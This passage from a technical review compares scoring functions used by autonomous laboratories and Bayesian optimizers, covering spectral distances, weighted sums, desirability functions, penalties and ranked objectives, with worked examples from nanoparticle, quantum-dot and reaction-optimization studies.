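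Matching raw heights in this way has a loophole known as pinching, where the warping squeezes a mismatched region until it has almost no width and stops counting. To avoid it, the software replaces each curve f with a function of its slope,

q(t) = sign(f′(t)) × √|f′(t)|,

and calculates

d_amplitude = the minimum over γ of ‖q₁ − (q₂∘γ)√γ′‖,

d_phase = arccos ∫√γ′(t) dt,

d = d_amplitude + d_phase.

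Here q₂∘γ is the second curve's function after warping, the double bars denote the overall size of the remaining difference, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. If the curves already line up, γ′ = 1 everywhere, the integral is 1 and the phase distance is 0. A simple warping that moves the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a phase distance of 0.10, and moving it to 0.7 gives 0.21. The distance keeps growing as the peak moves away, whether or not the curves overlap. In the table, the first two peaks have an amplitude distance of zero, so their whole score comes from position.

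In simulated campaigns to find the position and width of a target peak, estimates made with the new distance were on average about 0.1 units closer to the truth than those made with squared error. They settled after about 10 batches of four samples, while the squared-error estimates had not settled after 16 batches.

The laboratory result was less clear. Vaddi and colleagues used a robot to make gold nanorods with varying concentrations of silver nitrate and ascorbic acid. The target was the spectrum of a sample they had made, so they knew a solution existed and which concentrations produced it. After seven batches of four samples, the Euclidean and amplitude–phase campaigns had found similar matches.

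The two distances produced different surrogates. A coarse grid of extra experiments showed one region that gave rods, one that gave spheres and one that gave no nanostructures. The amplitude–phase surrogate had a broad plateau over the rod region, while the Euclidean one had a narrow spike near the target, which a campaign could easily miss if none of its early samples fell nearby. Vaddi and colleagues acknowledge that the Euclidean distance may be better for telling one kind of rod from another. With one campaign per distance, the experiment can't show which finds a target more reliably.

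The amplitude–phase distance makes a blank or smeared-out spectrum less attractive, but it takes more computation. It is also sensitive to noise in the spectrum because it uses slopes, and the search for the best warping adds some noise to the score. Researchers have to decide how much weight to give phase (position) relative to amplitude (shape). Vaddi and colleagues suggest giving phase more weight if particle size matters more than concentration. Like any distance between spectra, it cannot distinguish two samples whose spectra are the same.

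### Nine-tenths of the score on one wavelength

A score based on peak wavelength doesn't have the flat regions of squared error, because a peak 100 nanometres off always scores better than one 150 off. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Bespoke Nanoparticle Synthesis and Chemical Knowledge Discovery Via Autonomous Experimentations*, relied mostly on this feature. Their autonomous laboratory in Korea tried to reproduce three commercial silver nanoparticles whose recipes are secret, with main peaks at 513, 573 and 667 nanometres. The optimizer maximized

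fitness = −0.9 × |λ − λ_target| / A_λ − 0.07 × (1 − I) − 0.03 × W / A_W,

where λ is the peak wavelength, I its intensity and W its width at half height. A_λ and A_W are scaling constants. The printed formula lacks the absolute value, but the stated range of −1 to 0 requires it.

Only the first term depends on the target. The other two favour any strong, narrow peak, whatever the target's height and width. If each scaled quantity stays between 0 and 1, these two terms together can lower the fitness by at most 0.10, so every sample with the right peak wavelength scores −0.10 or better. A campaign stopped once its best fitness was above −0.1 and had not improved for five iterations, so the right wavelength was enough to meet the first condition.

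The small terms had some effect in practice. In the 573-nanometre campaign, the wavelength matched the target after about 120 experiments, but the width was still poor. By about 175, the optimizer had corrected the width too, mainly by using less citrate. All three campaigns finished within 200 experiments, and the main peaks matched very well.

The match was worse between 300 and 450 nanometres, where the spectra had a shoulder that differed from the target's. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the fitness function, which leaves out secondary peaks. The shoulder comes from spherical particles, while flat plates absorb at longer wavelengths. Microscopy confirmed that the samples were mixtures of the two shapes. Two were mostly plates, but the 513-nanometre sample contained similar numbers of plates and spheres.

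The weights also affected which reagents the optimizer explored. Citrate has little influence on peak wavelength, so the optimizer mostly tried extreme amounts of it. Further experiments by Yoo and colleagues showed that citrate controls the balance between spheres and plates. A researcher interested in particle shape would have wanted the campaign to explore citrate thoroughly, but the score barely rewarded doing so.

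A feature-based score like this is easy to interpret and guides the search well when the spectrum is still far from the target, but it leaves the rest of the curve almost unconstrained. A whole-spectrum comparison, perhaps applied only after the main peak is in place, would have included the shoulder.

### Quantum dots, where the light is the product

Quantum dots are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across that absorb light and re-emit it in a colour set by their size and composition. Manufacturers want them for displays and lamps, so much of their value lies in the spectrum they emit. This avoids much of the problem with silver and gold, because a mixture of particles that emits the right light may be acceptable.

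Epps, Bowen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Chemist*, built a flow reactor that made quantum dots from perovskites, a family of crystals whose composition is easy to adjust. They measured the energy of the emission peak, which sets the colour; its width, which is smaller for a purer colour; and the quantum yield, the fraction of absorbed light that the dots re-emit. They used predict-then-score, but predicted these properties with a set of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process.

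Each property rules out poor results that the others would allow. If colour were the only target, dots that barely glow could score well. Quantum yield is a better measure than raw brightness because it divides the light emitted by the light absorbed, so the optimizer can't raise the score just by adding more dots. Peak width penalizes a mixture whose average colour is right but whose individual dots vary.

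The reactor found recipes for eleven colours, from 1.9 to 2.9 electronvolts, in 30 hours and with less than 210 millilitres of starting solutions. On average, the recipes came within 3 millielectronvolts of their targets. Because the networks predicted the properties rather than the score, Epps and colleagues could reuse 275 earlier experiments for every target, even with a fresh batch of chemicals. The average error then fell to 1 millielectronvolt, and the pretrained system did better than all other methods for nine of the eleven colours.

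One drawback was the difficulty of measuring quantum yield during the reaction. The measurement normally requires a diluted sample, so Epps and colleagues had to design a flow cell only about 0.2 millimetres thick. A combined score also lets a gain in one property offset a loss in another, so dots of slightly the wrong colour can score highest if they are bright enough. All three properties were measured on fresh dots in liquid, so the score doesn't reflect how long the dots last, although poor stability is a well-known weakness of perovskites.

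Rainbow, a later system from the same laboratory, replaces the flow reactor with several robots and small batch reactors. *Autonomous multi-robot synthesis and optimization of metal halide perovskite nanocrystals* (Xu, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports using it to improve quantum yield and peak width at a chosen emission energy. Rainbow also varies the ligands, the molecules that coat each nanocrystal, which can play a key role in controlling its properties (NC State, 2025). The optimizer must therefore choose a ligand as well as adjust amounts, which makes the search larger.

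Rainbow's optical score is measured on dots made in a small reactor, and heat and mixing change with volume, so the score alone can't establish the university's claim that the move to manufacturing is seamless. A producer would want to measure the same three properties again at full scale.

The group has since also used a method that treats quantum yield and peak width as separate objectives, which avoids fixing the trade-off between them in advance. In *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots*, Jha, Mukhin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to dots whose colour they changed with light, for any chosen emission wavelength.

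### Targeting the arrangement of atoms

Another way to reduce the ambiguity is to measure something closer to structure. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design*, took a synthesis robot to MAX IV, a synchrotron in Sweden that produces intense X-rays. Atoms scatter X-rays in a pattern that depends on the distances between them. Software can turn the pattern, F(Q), into a second curve, G(r), which has peaks at the distances that separate many pairs of atoms. The objective compared both curves with simulated ones:

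loss = mean squared error in F(Q) + mean squared error in G(r).

They chose squared error after 540 simulated campaigns that compared objectives, algorithms and ways of scaling the data. This contradicts Vaddi and colleagues less than it may seem to. Neighbouring gold atoms are nearly the same distance apart in every gold particle, so the main peaks overlap with the target's as soon as any particles form. Flat regions, which hinder a search with a single movable peak, are therefore less of a concern.

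The first target was a ten-sided gold particle about 5 nanometres across. The robot adjusted 11 settings, including six liquids, the mixing speed and three lamps. After 24 random experiments, the optimizer took four more to produce a closer match than any of them, and by experiment 41 the measured curves closely resembled the target's. Anker and colleagues then compared the result with 1,965 candidate structures. Ten-sided particles were the best-fitting family, and the target was among the top candidates.

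Another advantage of a simulated target is that it contains no signal from leftover chemicals. Unreacted gold solution adds a broad bump to the measured pattern, so the optimizer can lower the loss by using up more gold. The best recipes had unusually high gold concentrations, about 3.5 millimolar, even though the objective had no separate yield term or amplitude gate.

For the second target, a 10-nanometre sphere with the atomic arrangement of bulk gold, the researchers rescored their stored patterns instead of starting again. Nine more experiments produced the right arrangement, but the particles measured about 7.5 nanometres. Anker and colleagues explain that their time at the synchrotron was running out.

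The objective may also have been only weakly sensitive to size. In a sphere of diameter D, the peaks of G(r) shrink with distance r by the factor 1 − 1.5(r/D) + 0.5(r/D)³. At 1 nanometre, this factor is 0.85 for a 10-nanometre sphere and 0.80 for a 7.5-nanometre one. At 3 nanometres, the longest distance included in the score, it is 0.56 and 0.43. The peaks of F(Q) also narrow as particles grow, so the loss does depend on size, but a particle with the right atomic arrangement and the wrong diameter can still come close to a good score.

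The journal version, *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), is more careful about what the match proves. Its abstract reports targeting two scattering patterns, whereas the earlier abstract reported the successful synthesis of two structures. It acknowledges that structurally related alternatives remain possible and that a real sample may contain a range of sizes and shapes. Scattering patterns are still much less ambiguous than absorption spectra, which can't resolve atomic structure. Scattering also works for materials without a strong optical resonance.

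The main drawback is limited access to beam time. The team had four days of it, and five people watched over the equipment. Each cycle took about 17 minutes, of which the X-ray measurements took only about two. Laboratory instruments can record similar data, but Anker and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower. As one compromise, they propose using fast spectroscopy for routine feedback and slower electron microscopy to distinguish structures whose patterns look alike.

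The score also did not measure whether the particles would stay apart in the liquid. When a chemist repeated the two best recipes by hand, the particles clumped. The team attributes this to differences in pouring, stirring and lighting, at a concentration where clumping is already likely. The robot measured each sample minutes after making it, so a recipe could score well even if its particles clumped by the next day.

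## Weighted sums and desirability functions

A robot that makes gold nanoparticles could check each sample for clumping as well as for its X-ray pattern. The researchers would then have two results per experiment to combine for the optimizer. Any formula that combines several objectives into one number is a scalarization. The simplest is the weighted sum,

S = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … ,

where each y is a measured result and each w is a weight that the researchers choose.

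### Weights as exchange rates

The weights set how much of one result the researchers would give up for another. If S = yield − 2 × time, with yield in percent and time in hours, an extra hour lowers S by as much as losing two percentage points of yield. If somebody starts recording time in minutes but keeps the weight of 2, an extra hour lowers S by 120 points. The optimizer will then favour the fastest reaction almost regardless of its yield.

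Rescaling each result to run from 0 to 1 over the range seen so far removes the units, but it makes the trade-off between objectives depend on that range. If yields have varied by 60 percentage points and times by 4 hours, equal weights make an hour worth 15 points of yield. If one very slow reaction then widens the range of times to 12 hours, an hour is worth only 5 points.

This can reverse a ranking. Recipe A yields 70% in 4 hours, and recipe B yields 60% in 3 hours. B takes an hour less but yields 10 percentage points less, so it ranks first before the slow reaction and second afterwards, even though the weights and both recipes are the same. A fixed range prevents this, but choosing the range is then part of choosing the weights.

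### A balanced condition that no weights select

Suppose three conditions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives, where higher is better. All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of results where a gain in one objective requires a loss in another. If the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives the balanced condition the highest sum.

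A balanced condition at (0.55, 0.55) would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.45 and 0.55, because it lies outside the straight line that joins the two extremes. A condition at (0.45, 0.45) lies inside that line, so no choice of w would select it. Weighted sums miss the parts of a front that bend inwards, and a front with such parts is called non-convex.

Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, tried 99 weights on a curve of this kind, and the weighted sum selected only the two ends. On that curve, the choice jumps from one end to the other as the weight passes 0.5, so a researcher who adjusts the weight by hand will never see a compromise.

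Weighted sums can select points in the middle of a front that bends outwards, but the weights are still a poor guide to the result. Frommann's second curve has this shape, and its formula implies that 52 of the 99 weights select an end of the curve.

The Chebyshev score avoids the problem by rating each condition by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal. With equal weights and an ideal of (1, 1), the two extremes each fall short by 1 and the balanced condition by 0.55, so the balanced condition scores best. In Frommann's test, a version of this score reached almost the whole inward-bending curve. That version included a very small weighted sum to break ties between conditions such as (0.45, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.9), which have the same largest shortfall.

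### Desirability functions

Another approach is to map each property to a value d between 0 (unacceptable) and 1 (fully satisfactory) with a desirability function, then combine these values. Harrington proposed this in 1965 for industrial quality control, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024). He used smooth curves, such as d = exp(−exp(−a − by)) for a property y that should be high and d = exp(−|(y − T)/b|ⁿ) for one that should be close to a target T. The constants a, b and n set the position and shape of the curves.

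In 1980 Derringer and Suich introduced curves that researchers define by stating limits. NIST's *Multiple responses*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formulas. For a property that should be high, with lower limit L and target T,

d = 0 if y < L,

d = ((y − L) / (T − L))ˢ if L ≤ y ≤ T,

d = 1 if y > T.

The formula for a property that should be low is the mirror image. A property that should hit a target has a two-sided function with an upper limit U as well:

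d = ((y − L) / (T − L))ˢ if L ≤ y ≤ T,

d = ((U − y) / (U − T))ᵗ if T ≤ y ≤ U,

d = 0 otherwise.

The exponent controls how close to the target a property must come to earn a good score. Halfway between L and T, d is 0.71 if s = 0.5, 0.50 if s = 1, and 0.25 if s = 2. A large exponent therefore suits a property that is of little use until it nears its target. (NIST and *Data‐driven multi‐objective optimization via grid compatible simplex technique and desirability approach* (2018), which applies these functions to chromatography, both describe the curves as bending the opposite way, so it is safer to follow the formula.)

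The overall desirability is usually a weighted geometric mean,

D = (d₁^w₁ × d₂^w₂ × …)^(1 / (w₁ + w₂ + …)).

The logarithm of D is a weighted average of the logarithms of the individual desirabilities, so the weights are still exchange rates, but between relative changes. With equal weights, halving one desirability cancels out doubling another.

### Arithmetic or geometric mean

The two means can disagree about which condition is better, even with equal weights.

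| | First desirability | Second desirability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| Condition B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.624 |

The arithmetic mean lets A's excellent first property make up for its weak second one. That is reasonable if the two properties are interchangeable, like the costs of two reagents paid from one budget, but less so for a film that has to be both transparent and conductive. *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) prefers the geometric mean because it stops good results on some properties from hiding a poor result on another.

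The weights can matter as much as the choice of mean. A scores higher under the arithmetic mean if the first property has more than 44% of the weight, and under the geometric mean if it has more than 55%. Outside that range, both means rank the same condition higher.

The geometric mean also solves the earlier problem, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) now score zero and (0.45, 0.45) scores highest. But this works only because the extremes contain zeros. If the extremes are instead (1, 0.3) and (0.3, 1), a balanced condition of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 with any weights. The better of the two extremes always scores at least 0.548, so no weights select the balanced condition.

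A desirability of zero can also rule out results that a researcher would accept. In Frommann's test, the geometric mean avoided both ends of the inward-bending curve because one desirability was zero at each end. Changing the weights could not have made it select either end.

### Sums and products in simulated molecular design

Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez (2026), in *The impact of reward scalarization and weight scheduling on optimization dynamics*, compared these formulas in a computer simulation. They trained a neural network to write molecular structures, rewarding it for molecules close to target values of two calculated properties: log P, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, and how easy the molecule should be to make. They converted both to desirabilities and combined them with equal weights, using a sum, a product (the geometric mean) or a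 Chebyshev score. They ran each version five times for 3,000 rounds of training.

The choice of formula made little difference when the target was broad. The sum, product and Chebyshev formulas also all worked when the target was narrow but close to the molecules the network already produced. When the target was narrow and distant, the sum failed in all five runs. Its reward stalled after about 1,000 rounds, while the product and Chebyshev versions kept improving. With the sum, the network ended up generating nearly identical molecules.

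A molecule that scores 1 on one property and 0 on the other gets 0.5 under an equally weighted sum and 0 under the product. The network settled on molecules with a good log P because small changes hardly affected the reward.

Changing the weights during training could also prevent the collapse. The best schedule for this target kept raising the weight of whichever property was furthest from its goal. Leuschner and Palomino-Hernandez measured progress by hypervolume, the area of outcomes that the results so far match or beat. With the sum, this schedule reached a hypervolume of 0.5 after about 1,600 rounds, compared with about 1,900 for random weights and about 2,800 for cycling through the properties one at a time. A schedule that favoured the property with the most variable results collapsed, as fixed weights did.

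The ranking of the formulas changed when the simulation added molecular weight as a third property. With a nearby target, the product reached a higher hypervolume than the sum. With a distant target, the sum did better on average, but its results varied widely between runs and included many similar molecules. The product gives almost no reward for progress on two properties while the third remains poor, so the network has little to learn from.

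The Chebyshev version made almost no progress with three properties. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, each is one third, so even a molecule that fails on all three properties scores 0.67. This narrows the range of possible rewards. Bayesian optimizers usually rescale their scores, so this problem may not occur in laboratory experiments that use these optimizers.

The same caution applies to the collapse under the sum. The network learned by gradually shifting its output, whereas a Bayesian optimizer can try a distant condition at any time. A one-sided result would still get a misleading score of 0.5, but an optimizer that explores has a better chance of finding a condition that scores higher.

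### A tyre compound with eighteen zeros

Derringer and Suich's example, which NIST reproduces, illustrates a weakness of the geometric mean. They wanted a rubber compound for tyre treads and ran 20 experiments, varying the amounts of silica, sulfur and a coupling agent. The compound needed an abrasion index above 120, a modulus (a measure of stiffness) above 1,000, an elongation at break between 400 and 600, and a hardness between 60 and 75. If any property falls outside its range, D is zero, however good the other properties are. Stat-Ease's *Desirability Details* describes the same rule in current experiment-design software.

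Only two of the 20 measured results meet all four requirements, so D is zero for the other 18. One of the 18 narrowly misses the abrasion requirement, with an index of 116, and comfortably meets the other three. Another has an elongation of 240, far below the lower limit. An optimizer that received only D couldn't distinguish between these two results.

Random variation makes this worse near a limit. Six of the experiments used the same central recipe, and their elongations were 380, 380, 390, 390, 430 and 430. Four of these six therefore score zero, and the other two are the only successes in the data.

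Derringer and Suich avoided the problem with predict-then-score, fitting a separate model for each property. Their best recipe lies roughly between the central recipe and the near miss, and has less sulfur than the central one. A model trained on D alone would have given them no reason to search in that direction.

The predicted desirabilities of the best recipe are 0.34 for abrasion, 1.0 for modulus, 0.49 for elongation and 0.76 for hardness, which gives D = 0.596. The modulus desirability is already at its cap of 1, so increasing the modulus further would not raise D. That is fine if the target was set high enough, but NIST notes that the modulus model fits poorly and recommends testing the recipe again.

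A cap in the wrong place can change which condition ranks first. Suppose the second desirabilities of conditions A and B, 0.40 and 0.60, come from readings of 40 and 60 on a scale with L = 0 and T = 100. If the researchers had set T to 40, both readings would score 1. The geometric means would become 0.95 for A and 0.81 for B, so A would rank first instead of B.

Fromer and Coley (2023), in *Computer-aided multi-objective optimization in small molecule discovery*, note that in drug design, higher solubility may bring no further benefit once enough of the drug dissolves, while stronger binding to the target protein is often better without limit. When a property's threshold is unknown, they recommend rewarding the property continuously and applying a threshold to the results afterwards.

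### Smoother curves and better limits

Chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurement, and industrial statistics offer several remedies. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem (2005), in *Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions*, use a curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1:

d = Φ((y − a) / b),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the midpoint between the two limits, and b is a quarter of the distance between them. For a yield with limits of 50% and 90%, the two kinds of curve compare as follows.

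| Yield | Derringer–Suich, s = 1 | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.0000003 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.014 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.977 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.994 |

The near miss at 48% now scores better than the failure at 20%, and a yield of 95% scores slightly better than one of 90%. JMP, a statistics program, also uses curves that never reach 0 or 1. It avoids the Derringer–Suich formulas because their corners can cause problems for its optimization algorithm. Smooth curves don't help much far below the limit, where all the scores are practically zero, so modelling each property separately is still worthwhile.

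Limits are harder to choose because researchers often have to set them before they know what is achievable. If a specialist can't name any, Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem suggest calculating a and b from the mean and standard deviation of a small initial sample. A result equal to the sample mean then gets a desirability of 0.5 whether or not it is good enough to use, so these limits reflect the initial data more than the requirements of the application.

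*A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) proposes first optimizing each objective alone. An objective's best value then gets a desirability of 1, and its worst value across these separate optima gets 0. These limits are realistic, but in a laboratory, finding them could mean running one campaign per objective before the main one.

It also matters whether the software scores the mean of the measurements or scores each measurement and then takes the mean. The six elongations of the central tyre recipe have a mean of 400, the lower limit, so the desirability of the mean is 0. Scored separately, the two successes each have a desirability of 0.3 and the rest have 0, so the mean desirability is 0.1. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem point out that the two approaches generally recommend different conditions.

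### A calculated green score

Software for autonomous experiments now includes built-in desirability functions. BayBE's *Objective*, a page of the user guide to a Bayesian optimization package, describes a version that uses either a geometric or an arithmetic mean. By default, the BayBE code uses the geometric mean with equal weights, fits one model per property, and requires the user to rescale every property. When the ranges are unknown, the guide suggests switching off the rescaling requirement and using a plain arithmetic mean. The units then determine how much each property counts, so a property measured in thousands can outweigh all the others.

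*La Agente Óptima*, from September 2026, describes a language-model agent that sets up and supervises such campaigns. In one of them, a flow reactor used light to attach a trifluoromethyl group to a molecule. The operator asked for greener conditions as well as a high yield but gave no formula for "greener", so the agent wrote one:

green score = 100 × (1 − (catalyst + reagent + oxidant + light) / 4).

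Each term runs from 0 to 1 over the allowed settings. The light term multiplies the lamp's intensity by the time in the reactor. The agent then combined the green score with the measured yield as

D = (yield / 100)^0.8 × (green score / 100)^0.2.

The software calculates the green score from the chosen conditions rather than from a measurement, so the optimizer can always raise it by using less of everything. A reaction at the lowest settings that made no product would score 0.20 with a weighted sum but zero with a geometric mean.

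Partway through, the operator asked what the software was optimizing. The agent explained that it was maximizing this single score and not searching for a Pareto front. After 20 valid experiments, the operator dropped the green score, and the objective for three more experiments was yield alone.

| Condition | Yield | Green score | Combined score, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frugal | 15.2% | 100 | 0.22 |
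| Best yield while both counted | 48.5% | 82.5 | 0.54 |
| Best yield after the change | 58.8% | 74.4 | 0.62 |

The last condition also has the highest combined score, so the original objective would have ranked it first. The green score, with a weight of 0.2, had little effect on D because all the green scores in the table are high. A drop in green score from 100 to 74.4 lowers D by only 6%, as much as a drop in yield from 58.8% to 54.6%.

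The limits of the green score were 0 and 100. If they had been 70 and 100, the second condition would have scored 0.47 and the third 0.45, reversing their order with the same weights. To judge whether weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reflect what they want, researchers also need to look at the limits, and preferably at how the formula ranks a few pairs of conditions.

The score also ignores the solvent and the choice of catalyst, though it includes the amount of catalyst. *La Agente Óptima* reports that the formula closely resembles ones the platform's operators had designed for earlier campaigns, which makes it a conventional choice but doesn't validate the weights.

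A human-directed campaign on the same platform reached a 70.9% yield in 50 experiments. The agent's campaign stopped after 23 experiments, used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less, including the cost of the language model. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective because there was only one campaign of each kind and the two stopped at different points.

### One number for an X-ray beam

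A beamline carries X-rays from a synchrotron to a sample through mirrors, magnets and apertures, which motors have to align. Morris, Rakitin and colleagues (2024), in *A general Bayesian algorithm for the autonomous alignment of beamlines*, wanted high flux (many X-rays per second) in a narrow beam. They maximized the power density, in logarithmic form:

log(flux) − log(horizontal width) − log(vertical width).

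This is a weighted sum, but the logarithms remove the problem with units. Measuring the widths in millimetres instead of micrometres adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking doesn't change. The weights also have a physical meaning, since doubling the flux exactly offsets doubling one of the widths.

The formula still lets a narrower beam make up for a large loss of flux. If the flux falls to a fifth and the width falls to a third in both directions, the power density rises by a factor of 1.8. This would help an experiment that needs a bright spot but hurt one that needs as many X-rays as possible.

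Morris and colleagues considered searching for a set of trade-offs instead. They concluded that this flexibility does not suit an autonomous beamline, which "must decide on a single best beam" and therefore needs a single number. Frommann makes a similar point about engineering, where the designer must still choose a solution from the Pareto front.

The argument shows that the beamline needs a rule for choosing by the time it delivers a beam, but not that the rule must exist before the search begins. A system could map the trade-offs first and apply a formula afterward, though this would take extra measurements. Those measurements would be of little use where physicists already agree on power density. The case for mapping first is stronger when nobody can say in advance how much yield to give up for a greener reaction, because researchers could then decide after seeing which combinations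 are possible.

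## Constraints and ranked objectives

Researchers who can't say how much yield they would give up for a cheaper reaction can often still say what yield they need. They can then set requirements for some properties and optimize the rest. This can also select a balanced condition that optimizing a weighted sum would never select. For example, if three conditions score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives, requiring at least 0.4 on the second rules out (1, 0), and (0.45, 0.45) then scores highest on the first.

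A hard constraint disqualifies any result outside the limit, however good its other properties are. A desirability of zero has the same effect in a geometric mean. A penalty lowers the score of such a result without disqualifying it. A ranking orders the requirements by importance, which determines the one to give up if the experiment can't meet them all.

Some limits can be applied without measurement. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of reagent combinations that chemists know will explode, which the software should exclude. Limits on measured properties such as purity are harder to apply, because nobody knows which conditions meet them until the experiments are done. One shortcut is to give every violation a very bad score. Gelbart and colleagues tried this when tuning a text-analysis program, and it did much worse than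 modelling the constraint separately, because the penalty creates jumps in the score.

### When a penalty is worth paying

Suppose a reaction's product may contain up to 5% impurity, and each additional percentage point of impurity raises the yield by two points. If the score is yield minus 1 for every point of impurity above the limit, each point above it still raises the score by 1, so the optimizer will go as far past the limit as the chemistry allows. With a penalty of 3 per point, exceeding the limit lowers the score, so the optimizer stops at 5%.

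With a squared penalty, the optimizer always goes slightly over the 5% limit, because the penalty for a very small excess is almost zero. If the score loses k times the square of the excess, the best excess is 1/k points, so the optimizer settles at 6% impurity for k = 1 and at 5.1% for k = 10.

Walker, Bannock and colleagues in John deMello's group used a squared penalty in a real flow reactor (*Tuning reaction products by constrained optimisation*, 2017). The reaction attaches side groups to C60, a ball of 60 carbon atoms, one after another. Molecules with one or two side groups are useful in electronic devices, but those with three often spoil them. The program adjusted temperature, reaction time and the ratio of the reagents, and made about 100 measurements per run.

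For each constrained property, the chemists state a preferred range and a margin by which a result may miss it. The program then minimizes

score = (f − f₀) / (Δ + |f − f₀|) + 2Σpᵢ² / (1 + Σpᵢ²).

Here f is the property to minimize, f₀ is its value in the best early mixture that met every limit, and Δ is the median difference from f₀. Each pᵢ is the amount by which a property misses its preferred range, divided by its margin. The first term lies between −1 and 1. A miss larger than the margin makes the penalty greater than 1, so the total is above zero, which is worse than the early mixture's score of zero. The margin therefore sets a hard limit beyond the soft limit of the preferred range.

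In the first run, the chemists set no limits and minimized the fraction of molecules with three side groups. That fraction fell to 0.1%, but 31.8% of the C60 had not reacted. They then required at least 90% useful product, with a margin of 30 percentage points. For three later runs, the table compares the best-scoring mixture with the best one inside the limits.

| Goal, with at least 90% useful product | Best score: useful / three side groups | Best within limits: useful / three side groups |
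|---|---|---|
| Fewest molecules with three side groups | 89.4% / 0.4% | 90.5% / 0.7% |
| The same, with at least four times as many single as double additions | 86.7% / 0.4% | 90.6% / 0.9% |
| Lowest ratio of single to double additions | 84.0% / 15.7% | 90.6% / 8.7% |

Every time, the mixture with the best score missed the 90% limit. In the first row, it missed by 0.6 points, which by the formula added about 0.0008 to the score. The reduction in unwanted molecules lowered the score by about 50 times as much. Few chemists would object to that trade, but the one in the third row is worse. Walker and colleagues designed the margin to allow such trades, so a chemist who wants a firm limit should choose the best-scoring mixture that meets it.

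They favour limits, arguing that chemists find them easier to state than weights. In an earlier quantum-dot campaign, a weighted product heavily penalized wavelength errors of a few nanometres, even when the dots became much brighter. An acceptable range of wavelengths would have expressed the preference directly.

Setting limits still requires some idea of what is possible. In another run, the chemists asked for at least twice as many double additions as single ones, and for 90% useful product. None of the 100 mixtures met both limits, and in the best-scoring one, 20.1% of the molecules had three side groups. The chemists could see the trade-off in the data, so they relaxed the ratio and found an acceptable mixture on the 21st measurement of the next run.

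### Chimera, step by step

Häse, Roch and Aspuru-Guzik (2018), in *Chimera*, object that a method like Walker's needs substantial prior knowledge to set the limits. Chimera asks for a ranking instead, with a tolerance for each objective. The software then works as follows:

1. After each round of experiments, it turns the tolerances into satisfaction thresholds, the levels beyond which the next objective in the ranking begins to count. A 10% tolerance accepts results whose distance from the best is at most 10% of the observed range. For lower objectives, this range includes only experiments that met the threshold one level up.
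2. For each experiment, it finds the highest-ranked objective that misses its threshold. Only that objective determines the experiment's score.
3. It shifts the scores so that an experiment that fails lower in the ranking comes out ahead of one that fails higher up.
4. It puts experiments that meet every threshold at the top and compares them on the main objective.
5. It replaces the abrupt switches between objectives with steep S-shaped curves, which are easier for an optimizer to handle.

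Suppose yield ranks first and cost second, and the current thresholds are a yield of at least 70% and a cost of at most €40.

| Experiment | Yield | Cost | First threshold missed | Compared on | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | €36 | none | yield | 1 |
| B | 74% | €38 | none | yield | 2 |
| C | 72% | €48 | cost | cost | 3 |
| D | 92% | €75 | cost | cost | 4 |
| E | 69% | €12 | yield | yield | 5 |

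D has by far the best yield but ranks below C, because both meet the yield threshold and C is cheaper. E misses the yield threshold by one percentage point and comes last despite being the cheapest. If the yield threshold were 65%, E would meet both thresholds and rank third. Thresholds can matter as much as weights do, so researchers who rank their objectives still have to decide how much is enough.

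Relative tolerances also make the thresholds shift as results come in. If yields so far run from 0 to 60%, a 10% tolerance puts the threshold at 54%. A single result of 90% raises it to 81%, and the previous best experiment now fails. A relative tolerance is convenient when nobody knows what yield to expect, but it makes the threshold depend on the best result so far, which may have little to do with the yield the chemists need.

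Häse and colleagues compared Chimera with Walker's penalty on a neural network trained on 1,500 real experiments to simulate a robot. The aims, in order of priority, were a strong signal from a liquid chromatograph, a small sample and a short run. When the limits were achievable, the two methods performed similarly. An explicit order is most useful when no settings can meet all the limits. In that case, Chimera reached an acceptable signal in fewer experiments and an acceptable sample volume much sooner, but exceeded the time limit, which ranked last. On six mathematical test problems, Chimera's predicted optimum was closer to the true one in four, about as close in one and slightly further away in one.

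Christensen, Yunker and colleagues (2021), in *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization*, used Chimera in a physical laboratory. Their robot ran a Suzuki coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two carbon fragments and here can give two isomers. The objectives, in ranked order, were a high yield of the wanted isomer, a low yield of the other, little palladium and little of one reagent, each with a 10% tolerance. The second campaign dropped the reagent objective and included a choice of 23 ligands, molecules that bind to the palladium and steer the reaction. It reached a 73% yield, with 2.5 parts of the wanted isomer to one of the other.

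That recipe used 3.8 mol% palladium, although the robot could have used 5 mol% and higher loadings tended to improve the yield. Christensen and colleagues credit the ranking for the lower loading. This is plausible but untested, because they ran no campaign without the ranking. The larger gain over the first campaign's 65% came with a better set of ligands, which is unrelated to the objective.

### BoTier's formula

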